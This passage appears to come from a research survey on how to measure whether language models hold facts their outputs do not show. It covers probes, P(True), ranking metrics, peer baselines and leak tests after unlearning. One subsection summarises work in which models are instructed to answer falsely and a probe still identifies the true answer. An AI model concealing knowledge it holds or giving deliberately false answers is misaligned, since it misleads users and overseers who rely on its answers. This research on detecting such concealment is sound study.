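The 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured cannot come from a misplaced cut-off. K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount *b* to both scores never changes which is higher:

$$S(q,a) + b > S(q,\tilde{a}) + b \iff S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})$$

This holds even if *b* differs from one question to the next. P(True) ranks answers by a logit margin, so *Inside-Out* includes the baseline that Villuri and colleagues say every probing study should have. The probe beat that baseline in all twelve settings.

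An offset could matter indirectly through rounding. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave scores of 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926, which all match multiples of 1/256, the only values between 0.5 and 1 that a common 16-bit number format can store. If the scores were rounded to this format, only 26 values were available above 0.9, and a model that leans towards "CORRECT" would produce many ties, which K counts as failures. Ranking answers by the unrounded margin would avoid the ties caused by rounding, though nobody has published how many ties there were.

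A misaligned readout could explain much more of the gap. For P(True), the model is prompted to answer with the letter "A" or "B", and the 4B model's margin ranked conclusions backwards when the labels were arbitrary like these. P(True) was the best of the three external scores, so it was probably not reversed in general, but the model may have matched the letters to the verdicts poorly for some questions. Averaging over both orders of the options, or using the words "correct" and "incorrect" as labels, would be easy to try and would still count as an external score.

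*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives direct evidence that misaligned readouts occur with facts. It compared probes with logit margins in six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, using pairs of true and false statements about the same subject. For the final versions of the models, the probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.95, and the margins had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.92 (converted here from another measure of ranking). The probe's AUC was higher in all six models, by 0.02 to 0.06. These gaps are modest, but a cut-off cannot explain them because AUC does not depend on one.

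Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", produced a much larger gap in some base models. In the base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, while the margin's AUC was about 0.27, well below chance. The margin seemed to depend on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, raised the margin's AUC to the maximum of 1. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold cannot produce a ranking below chance, so Villuri and colleagues' main explanation doesn't cover such cases.

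The same study shows how much an untrained readout can improve with labels. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. On new news texts, the margin's AUC was nearly 1 after training with correct labels and about 0.54 after training with random ones. Before this training, probes could already separate similar texts well. The number of labels is close to the 2,000 questions used to train the probe in *Inside-Out*, where P(True) received no labels. But a trained readout, like a probe, can learn cues that hold only for its training material. On short chat messages, the model trained with correct labels ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round, with an AUC of about 0.34, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat.

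The probe's lead of 0.01 for the larger models in the logic task is in pooled AUC, so its lead on K could be larger. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, early in a response, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

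The logic and maze tasks also don't test factual recall, because their prompts contain everything needed to reach the verdict. Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues didn't intervene inside the models to test whether the information their probes found affects the models' answers.

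## What a correctness probe's score stands for: three tests from 2026

A probe trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones may learn something that usually accompanies correctness instead. Villuri and colleagues showed that a probe can score well from the look of an answer alone. A probe might also detect the model's own assessment of the answer, or how easy the question is for any model. In these cases, a high score is weaker evidence of which facts the model holds.

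### When the model's verdict is wrong

Lu tests whether probes track an answer's correctness or the model's own judgement of it. For each question, a model writes eight answers, and Lu keeps one correct and one wrong answer if both occur. Lu then asks the model in a separate message whether it believes its answer is correct. Lu takes the hidden state from the last token of the answer, which comes before that message, so the message cannot affect it.

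Each answer is correct or wrong, and the model endorses or rejects it, which makes four groups. A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the model's verdict will both rank correct, endorsed answers above wrong, rejected ones, so those two groups cannot show which of the two a probe tracks. The probes make opposite predictions only when the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one.

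Lu computes two directions from the average hidden state *μ* of each group:

$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{\text{correct, endorsed}} - \mu_{\text{correct, rejected}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong, endorsed}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, rejected}})\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{\text{correct, endorsed}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, endorsed}}) + (\mu_{\text{correct, rejected}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, rejected}})\right]$$

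The first direction captures how the state changes between rejected and endorsed answers that are both correct or both wrong. The second captures how it changes between wrong and correct answers that received the same verdict. The third is the average state for all correct answers minus the average state for all wrong ones. It ignores the verdicts, so it is the closest of the three to an ordinary correctness probe.

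Lu fitted the directions on maths problems and tested them on questions about which actor played a film character, then did the reverse. The table gives the probability that a wrong answer the model endorsed scores higher than a correct one it rejected. This probability would be below 0.5 for a direction that tracked correctness.

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Judgement direction | Correctness direction | Plain direction |
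|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, films | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, maths | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, films | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films, maths | 0.572 | 0.566 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths, films | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films, maths | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths, films | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
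| OLMo-3-7B | Films, maths | 0.776 | 0.559 | 0.686 |

In every test, every direction's scores agreed more with the model's verdict than with the truth. Measured against the truth, the correctness direction had an AUC of 0.167 to 0.441, where chance is 0.5. It also scored below chance on new questions from the same task in seven of eight cases (the exception was Llama on maths, at 0.693), so changing the task was not the main cause of the low scores.

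### A poor direction can miss a good signal

The hidden states may still contain information about correctness despite these results. In this invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. Being correct raises both, and being endorsed raises only the second.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score on the correctness direction (2, 2) | First number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | (1, 4) | 10 | 1 |
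| Correct, rejected | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −4) | −10 | −1 |

The correctness direction ranks the endorsed wrong answer above the rejected correct one, even though the first number identifies every correct answer. A classifier trained on enough such conflicts could learn to use only that number. Lu tested differences between averages and notes that the study doesn't cover nonlinear probes or probes adapted to a task. The probe in *Inside-Out* is a trained classifier, so it might do better, but it would learn to do so only if its training pairs include many conflicts.

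Lu also ran a regression on answers to the same question and found that, with the verdict held fixed, correct answers scored roughly 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher than wrong ones on the correctness direction. Endorsement made a larger difference, about 0.7 to 1.4. The remaining effect of correctness may be knowledge that the verdict doesn't reflect. It may also come from the strength of the verdict, since the analysis treats a 71% "Yes" and a 99% "Yes" alike.

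The selection of questions also limits these results. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. For OLMo on maths, 1,584 of 5,549 questions had both a correct and a wrong answer, and only 362 of those had confident verdicts. The sample therefore cannot show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. Some rejections may also come from a general tendency to answer "No", since Llama rejected two-thirds of its correct film answers in the final sample.

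### Does following the verdict count against hidden knowledge?

K compares only answers to the same question, while Lu's AUCs mostly compare answers to different questions. The study's counts show how often a verdict would decide a same-question comparison. Across the four models, the film questions provide 5,860 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Share (%) |
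|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Rejected | 1,830 | 31 |
| Rejected | Endorsed | 218 | 4 |
| Endorsed | Endorsed | 711 | 12 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 3,101 | 53 |

A score that copied the yes-or-no verdict would rank 31% of the pairs correctly and 4% wrongly, and would tie on the other 65%. Most of K therefore depends on how a score ranks two answers with the same verdict. In the Volvo example, P(True) failed on three pairs, and in each it had rated both answers above 0.92.

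Gekhman and colleagues count P(True), which is the model's own judgement, as external. Whatever a probe shares with it is therefore not hidden, because a researcher could have got it by asking. But this overlap can't explain the probe's lead. On the same pairs,

$$K_{\text{probe}} - K_{P(\text{True})} = \text{share only the probe gets right} - \text{share only } P(\text{True}) \text{ gets right}$$

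A probe that ranked answers exactly as P(True) does would have no lead over it, so the probe's lead in *Inside-Out* must come from pairs of answers that the two scores rank differently. On those pairs, the probe may detect facts that the model's judgement misses, or it may just measure the same judgement more precisely than one prompt does.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by averaging P(True) over several prompts and then sorting the answer pairs by the gap between the two answers' averages. If the probe outperforms P(True) only on pairs where the averages are nearly tied, it is probably a finer measure of the same judgement. If it also does so where the wrong answer has a much higher average, the case for hidden knowledge is much stronger. Changing only the answer labels between prompts may not help much, because when Lu asked for verdicts on multiple-choice answers with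 the letters X and Y and then swapped the letters' meanings, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98.

Both explanations have some evidence behind them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each answer and then try again. The score from a probe on the line break after the first answer correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the later verdict, so the probe mostly measured a verdict the model would go on to express.

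The hidden state also helped predict whether a revised answer would be right, while the model's outputs did not. In 856 cases where the model replaced a wrong answer with a new one, a probe scored an AUC of 0.614. A classifier that used the model's stated confidence, answer probability and verdict scored 0.475, no better than chance. The probe's modest advantage is in predicting which questions the model can correct, not in judging which of two given answers is right.

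### Wrong answers the model has learned well

A wrong answer can also produce an internal state like that of a correct one because the model strongly associates the answer with the subject. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but texts often mention him together with Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such errors resemble recalled facts. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change exceeded the average for correct answers.

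Llama-3-8B gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers. Existing detection methods separated correct answers from the other errors with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. A probe with a good overall score may therefore mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. In an *Inside-Out* list, "Chicago" would be a much harder test of the probe than a city with no link to Obama.

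### Another model's hidden states

Some of what a probe detects may have little to do with the model being probed. Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's hidden states often predicted a second model's success about as well as the second model's own states did, probably because models tend to get the same questions right.

To remove this overlap, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The advantage of about 5% that the model's own states then had on factual questions is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

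$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{peer}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{peer}}}$$

The difference in AUC is smaller. In a version of the test that included the larger Qwen-3-32B as a peer, Gemma-2-9B's average advantage across layers on trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the peer's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. At the best layer, the three main models had advantages of 0.03 to 0.08 on factual questions.

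Testing on disagreements also puts the peer at a disadvantage. A probe that perfectly detected the peer's own success would rank all these questions in reverse and get an AUC of 0. Even a probe on the target model that did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, would then seem to have a large advantage. The size of the advantage therefore doesn't measure how much private information the target model has.

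Other results make it likely that the models have some private information. A text-embedding model doesn't have this handicap, because it gives no answers of its own. The models' own states still did slightly better than its states on the full factual sets. On disagreements, this advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15, which fits a signal that builds up as the model recalls a fact. On maths problems, the models' own states had no consistent advantage at any depth, perhaps because a problem's difficulty is visible in its text.

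Much of the signal on factual questions comes from familiar names and topics. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage for a model predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from a multiple-choice question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. They tested on all questions, so agreement between the models could have hidden a small advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives another reason to include outside baselines. In the self-knowledge tests it examines, a linear probe on the input's token vectors, before any layer has processed them, did as well as the model itself.

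Ashuach and colleagues probed only the question, but a peer baseline for K would also have to show the peer the candidate answers. That creates a new problem, because the peer could then judge the answers from its own knowledge. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. If Llama's hidden states ranked Gemma's candidates well, that might only mean that both models know facts such as who makes the Volvo B58.

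A better peer would be good with language but know few facts, like the model trained on anonymised text in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. If a probe on that model ranked the candidates well, general plausibility would be enough to produce the ranking. The gap between its score and the higher score of Gemma's own probe would be a more convincing measure of the facts Gemma holds.

### The true answer among decoys

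Investigators sometimes test whether a suspect knows the details of a crime by mentioning the true detail among plausible decoys and measuring the suspect's reaction to each. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The probe reads the hidden state *h* at the last token of each option. Its direction *w* comes from *N* questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to deceive. With four options, it is

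$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(h_{q,\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} h_{q,\text{decoy } j}\right)$$

On new questions, the option that scores highest along *w* counts as the one the model recognises. Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers and found that the probe still picked the true answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

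A probe's score on questions the model can't answer is a better baseline than chance, because the correct option may still stand out by its wording or the model may know enough to rule out a decoy. In one of Dingeto's experiments, training Gemma-2-9B to forget a set of facts lowered recognition from 0.85 to 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.49. The baseline for unknown questions was 0.35, so the remaining recognition was about what the probe finds when a model doesn't know the answer. Measured from chance, which was 0.25, the model would seem to keep almost a quarter of its original lead.

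The direction also seems to affect the model's choices. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

But Dingeto's method tests for concealed knowledge, which the model can state when it answers honestly. *Inside-Out* looks for facts that the model's outputs fail to show even when it answers honestly. Dingeto's method would class such facts as unknown and include them in the baseline, so subtracting the baseline could remove the knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues want to find. The test also can't separate truth from the model's judgement, because the two agree on every question it counts as known.

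Dingeto ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to *Inside-Out*, letting an honest model answer trivia questions freely and using its answers as the candidates. On questions with both correct and wrong candidates, the probe picked a correct one 71% of the time, compared with 56% for a method based on how often the model gave each answer, 54% for a text-only method and 42% for chance. The comparison did not include P(True), so a better external score might have narrowed the probe's lead.

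For K, a safer baseline would use facts that the model cannot have learned, such as events after its training. Researchers would build the candidate lists in the usual way and calculate K for both the probe and the best external score. Writing these baselines as K⁰, the adjusted gap is

$$\left(K_{\text{probe}} - K^0_{\text{probe}}\right) - \left(K_{\text{external}} - K^0_{\text{external}}\right)$$

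Suppose the probe scores 0.80 on ordinary facts and 0.60 on later events, while P(True) scores 0.60 and 0.52. The probe leads by 0.20 on ordinary facts and by 0.08 on later events, where it gains more than P(True) from cues that don't require the fact. Subtracting the second lead from the first leaves 0.12. This correction could matter a great deal, because Ye and colleagues' classifier had a large lead on events after OLMo 2's training.

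## The same answers scored under every definition

Each study so far used its own models, questions and candidate answers, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the definitions. Two invented questions make their effect easier to see, because the same probabilities can be scored under every definition. For both questions, each candidate answer is a single token, only one is right, and the model never gives an answer outside the candidates.

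| Invented question | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08 |
| Near miss | 0.30 | 0.35, and 35 others at 0.01 each |

### Known or unknown?

The percentages below are the chance of passing each rule. The samples have a temperature of 1 unless the table gives another.

| Rule | Long shot | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer is right | fails | fails |
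| One sample is right | 2% | 30% |
| At least 5 of 8 samples are right (WikiProfile's pass mark) | about 0% | 6% |
| The right answer is the most frequent of 10 samples | about 0% | 35% |
| At least 1 of 10 samples is right (pass@10) | 18% | 97% |
| At least 1 of 50 samples is right | 64% | about 100% |
| At least 1 of 100 samples is right (pass@100) | 87% | about 100% |
| At least 1 of 160 samples is right, at a temperature of 0.5 | 13% | about 100% |
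| K, by answer probability | 0/3 = 0 | 35/36 = 0.97 |
| K*, by answer probability | 0 | 0 |

The two questions get the same score under greedy decoding and K*, although the model is 15 times as likely to answer the near miss correctly as the other question. Their K scores are very different, but only because the near miss has 35 wrong answers that the model almost never gives. Without those, its K would also be 0.

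The long shot's result depends mostly on the sampling budget. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) used the 50-sample rule to find out which identifiers from two biomedical vocabularies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already held. The long shot passes this rule more often than the 160-sample rule, because the 160-sample rule lowers the temperature to 0.5, which cuts the right answer's probability from 2% to about 0.09%.

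*KScope* (2025) sorts a model's knowledge into five categories instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The answers that the model's distribution favours are called its knowledge modes, and the category depends on how many there are and whether the right answer is among them. If an answer needs a probability of 0.25 to count as a mode, the long shot has two modes, both wrong, and is classed as conflicting wrong knowledge. The near miss is classed as conflicting correct knowledge. If the cut-off is 0.32, each question has only one mode, and both are classed as consistent wrong knowledge.

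Usable information and description length can't score a single question, because they measure how well a predictor does on a whole set of labelled examples.

### Subtracting the output's score from the probe's

Suppose a probe ranks the right answer first for both questions, so its K, K* and top-choice accuracy are all 1. The gap under each measure is then 1 minus the output's score, and the gaps are very different.

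| Measure of the output | Gap, long shot | Gap, near miss | Is the subtraction valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes, if both choose from the same candidates |
| One sample | 0.98 | 0.70 | No, it compares a random draw with a top choice |
| pass@10 | 0.82 | 0.03 | No, it compares ten attempts with one choice |
| pass@100 | 0.13 | 0.00 | No, it compares a hundred attempts with one choice |
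| K | 1.00 | 0.03 | Yes |
| K* | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

The greedy comparison works here because the answers are single tokens from a known list. With real models, greedy decoding can produce any text, while the probe chooses from candidates the researcher supplies. Multiple-choice tests remove this difference. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compared a model's accuracy with that of a probe choosing from the same options. The probe did better in every comparison, though it had the advantage of labelled training examples.

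A fair version of pass@10 would have the probe and answer probability each select one answer from the same ten samples. For the long shot, the probe succeeds whenever the right answer is among the ten samples, which happens 18% of the time, and answer probability almost never succeeds. For the near miss, the probe succeeds 97% of the time, and answer probability succeeds about 1% of the time because it selects the 0.35 answer whenever it is sampled. The gap is therefore 0.18 for the long shot and 0.96 for the near miss.

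K ranks the questions in the opposite order, with gaps of 1.00 and 0.03, though both comparisons are valid. The order reverses because answer probability earns credit under K for ranking the correct answer above the near miss's 35 rare wrong answers.

The result also depends on how the two questions are combined. Averaging K for answer probability across the questions gives 0.49. Counting each right-wrong pair equally gives 0.90, because 35 of the 39 pairs are in the right order. Pooling the answers to both questions gives an AUC of 0.92, mostly because the long shot's right answer scores higher than the near miss's 35 rare wrong answers. If the probe scored 1 on all three measures, it would lead answer probability by 0.51, 0.10 and 0.08, respectively.

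With real models, the result can be higher either within questions or across them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a certainty score based on logits in models that reason before answering. For Qwen3-32B, the score reached 0.647 within questions and 0.734 across them. For Gemma4-26B, it reached 0.568 within questions and 0.498 across them, although the uncertainty around that difference was large.

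### K* and the number of wrong answers

K* is harder to achieve on a longer list of candidate answers. If a scoring function ranks the right answer above each wrong one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it ranks the right answer first on 77% of questions with 5 wrong candidates (0.95⁵) and on 8% of questions with 50 (0.95⁵⁰).

In practice, the comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same right answer. If its score is unusually high, it will probably win all of them. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* gives the general formula, which psychologists use for tests where people pick one option:

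$$P(\text{right answer first}) = \int f(x) \prod_{j=1}^{d} F_j(x)\, dx$$

Here *f* describes how likely each score *x* is for the right answer, and *F_j*(*x*) is the chance that wrong answer *j* scores below *x*. The formula multiplies these chances at each *x*, then averages the products over all values of *x*. In an example from *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, accuracy is 0.74 with two options, 0.64 with three and 0.58 with four. Treating the comparisons as independent would give 0.55 with three options and 0.41 with four.

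Some questions are also easier than others. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, show how accuracy depends on the number of classes when a classifier scores each class separately. Applied to candidate answers, with *d* wrong ones drawn at random from a large pool, their result is

$$P(\text{right answer first}) = \mathbb{E}\left[U^d\right] \ge K^d$$

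*U* is the share of the pool that the right answer outscores on a given question, and K is its average. The inequality holds because raising *U* to a power gives more weight to questions with a high *U*. So 0.95 to the power *d* is the lowest possible value when the average K is 0.95. The next table shows how far above this the true value can be, with an average K of 0.95 in all three columns.

| Wrong candidates | Independent comparisons (%) | Scores follow two bell curves of equal width (%) | Perfect on 90% of questions, random on the rest (%) |
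|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 | 83 | 92 |
| 50 | 8 | 53 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 35 | 90 |

Nobody can therefore work out K* from an average K, and studies with lists of different lengths can't compare their K* directly. Zheng and colleagues also give a way to convert a result to a shorter list. If the right answer outscores *r* of *D* wrong candidates, the chance that it outscores all of *d* drawn at random from them is

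$$\frac{\binom{r}{d}}{\binom{D}{d}}$$

For the near miss, *r* is 35 and *D* is 36, and K* is 0 on the full list. Cutting the list to three randomly drawn wrong answers, as many as the long shot has, raises K* to 1 in 92% of draws.

Lee and Son (2026) measured how list length affects real models in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. Each model had to find the one misspelt sentence in a list of Korean sentences. The same 30 misspelt sentences appeared 1,000 times each, with different correctly spelt sentences as distractors. With distractors of every difficulty, EXAONE-4.0-32B fell from 81% with four options to 14% with a hundred, and Gemini-3-Pro fell from 99% to 86%. With easier distractors, EXAONE still scored 71% with a hundred options. *CLEAR* (2026) found that each added distractor also lowered accuracy on medical questions.

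Chance accuracy also falls, from 25% to 1%. Lee and Son correct for this with the same rescaling that Yona and colleagues use for coverage, which gives EXAONE 0.75 with four options and 0.13 with a hundred. The power rule, which assumes independent comparisons, predicts a raw score of about 0.1% with a hundred options, which is again far too low. Part of EXAONE's drop comes from the order of the options, since it picked one of the first ten options 31 percentage points more often than the right answer appeared among them. Scoring candidates one at a time, as *Inside-Out* does, avoids this problem.

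### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What counts as knowing | Access needed | Training used | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked completion | The right answer scores highest | Token probabilities | None | 1/*N* for *N* balanced candidates, otherwise the score for always giving the most common answer |
| Controlled extraction | A trained prompt succeeds where the controls fail | Model weights | Facts with the same relation | The controls' score |
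| Greedy answer | The written answer is right | Text | None | The score for always giving the most common answer |
| pass@k | At least one of *k* samples is right | Text | None | The share of questions that *k* guesses cover |
| K from outputs | Right answers outscore wrong ones | Token probabilities | Usually none | 0.5 |
| K from a probe | Right answers outscore wrong ones | Hidden states | Labelled answers to other questions | 0.5 |
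| K* | Every right answer outscores every wrong one | As for K | As for K | 1/(*d* + 1) with one right answer and *d* wrong ones |
| Usable information and description length | A limited predictor can easily extract the label | Hidden states | Labelled answers | No bits saved |
| Encoded (WikiProfile) | The model passes either task that includes the source passage | Text | None | Unknown |
| Known (WikiProfile) | The model passes all four questions | Text | None | Near 0 for facts that are hard to guess |

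In the next table, a false positive is a fact that passes even though the model doesn't hold it, and a false negative is a fact that fails even though the model holds it.

| Definition | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|
| First-ranked completion | A guess from common answers or the look of a name | An awkward template, or a synonym that takes first place |
| Controlled extraction | A pattern in the training facts that the controls miss | A fact that the controls can also predict |
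| Greedy answer | A lucky guess | A right answer just behind a wrong one |
| pass@k | A guess from a small set of answers, or a grading error | A rare answer, or one that top-p excludes |
| K from outputs | Wrong candidates that are too easy | A score that measures wording more than truth |
| K from a probe | A probe that has learned plausibility or general facts | A probe trained on too few or unsuitable examples |
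| K* | A short list | One mislabelled candidate |
| Usable information and description length | Clues in the text that any network passes on | A family of predictors that is too simple |
| Encoded (WikiProfile) | Inference from the passage | A fact that the model learned from a different text |
| Known (WikiProfile) | Reasoning from other facts | One faulty question, or failure in one direction only |

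### Which definition for which purpose

To predict what users will see, researchers should measure the accuracy of single answers, using the product's prompt, temperature and reasoning mode. On the near miss, users would get the right answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never with greedy decoding. Researchers couldn't predict either rate from the K of 0.97. They should also test several wordings, because users won't all phrase a question as the benchmark does.

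An estimate of what elicitation could recover has to assume a particular method. If the method is to sample answers and choose one, pass@k sets the limit, and the accuracy of the chosen answer shows how close the method gets. Researchers can also test reasoning directly, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that models encode but don't directly know. Its distinction between storage and recall also suggests how to improve models. A bigger model or more training data can help with facts that a model hasn't stored, while later training may help it recall the ones it has. A probe's K may reveal facts worth trying to elicit, but it doesn't show that any method can get the model to state them.

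Checking that a fact is absent calls for the most lenient tests, because the costly mistake is to miss a fact that is still there. This comes up in unlearning, where developers train a model to forget private or dangerous material. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that models which seem to have forgotten something under greedy decoding often reveal it under repeated sampling. Their measure gives each response a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and takes the expected maximum over *k* responses:

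$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k. With graded scores, it also counts partial leaks. Suppose three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The maximum is 0.5 for one of the three possible pairs and 0.9 for the other two, so the estimate of leak@2 is the average of these maximums, about 0.77.

One of their examples also shows why such a test needs a baseline. Three models were trained to forget a news article about bus route 669 replacing route 666 to Hel in Poland. They wrote irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each gave the number 669 at least once in 64 samples. A comparison model retrained without the article also gave 669 at least once. Since 669 is an easy guess after 666, some apparent leaks may be guesses. Researchers should therefore compare the leak rate with that of a model that never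 saw the material.

A low K is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The long shot has the lowest possible K by answer probability, but 100 samples would probably include the answer, and 149 would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Sampling alone can only set an upper limit on an answer's probability, so a thorough check also needs other wordings, prompts with helpful context and, where the weights are available, a probe.

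### What a hidden-knowledge claim should report

At a minimum, researchers who claim that a model has hidden knowledge should report the following:

- The facts tested, the questions left out and the reason for leaving them out.
- The source of the candidate answers, the number of right and wrong ones per question, any answers added by hand and the grader's error rate. It also helps to show that the list covers most of what the model would say. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for Mistral on questions about authors, the last 200 of 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers collected.
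- The absolute scores of the probe and the outputs on the same metric, along with the chance level. For K*, this includes the length of the lists.
- The prompts, temperature, top-p setting, number of samples and amount of reasoning behind the output's score.
- Every external score tried, including the logit margin or P(True) under several prompts, and at least one external score trained on the same labels as the probe.
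- The probe's training data, how it was kept apart from the test facts, and the way the researchers chose the probe's layer. Villuri and colleagues set a good example by choosing the layer again for each test structure, using only the training structures.
- The same probe's results on a network with random weights and on facts that the model can't have learned, such as later events. A probe on another model's hidden states is a useful addition, provided the researchers consider what that model knows.
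- Results within questions as well as pooled ones, with confidence intervals that resample whole questions. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so resampling them one by one makes a result look more certain than it is.
- The probe's results on pairs where the model's own judgement favours the wrong answer, the kind of conflict that Lu tested.
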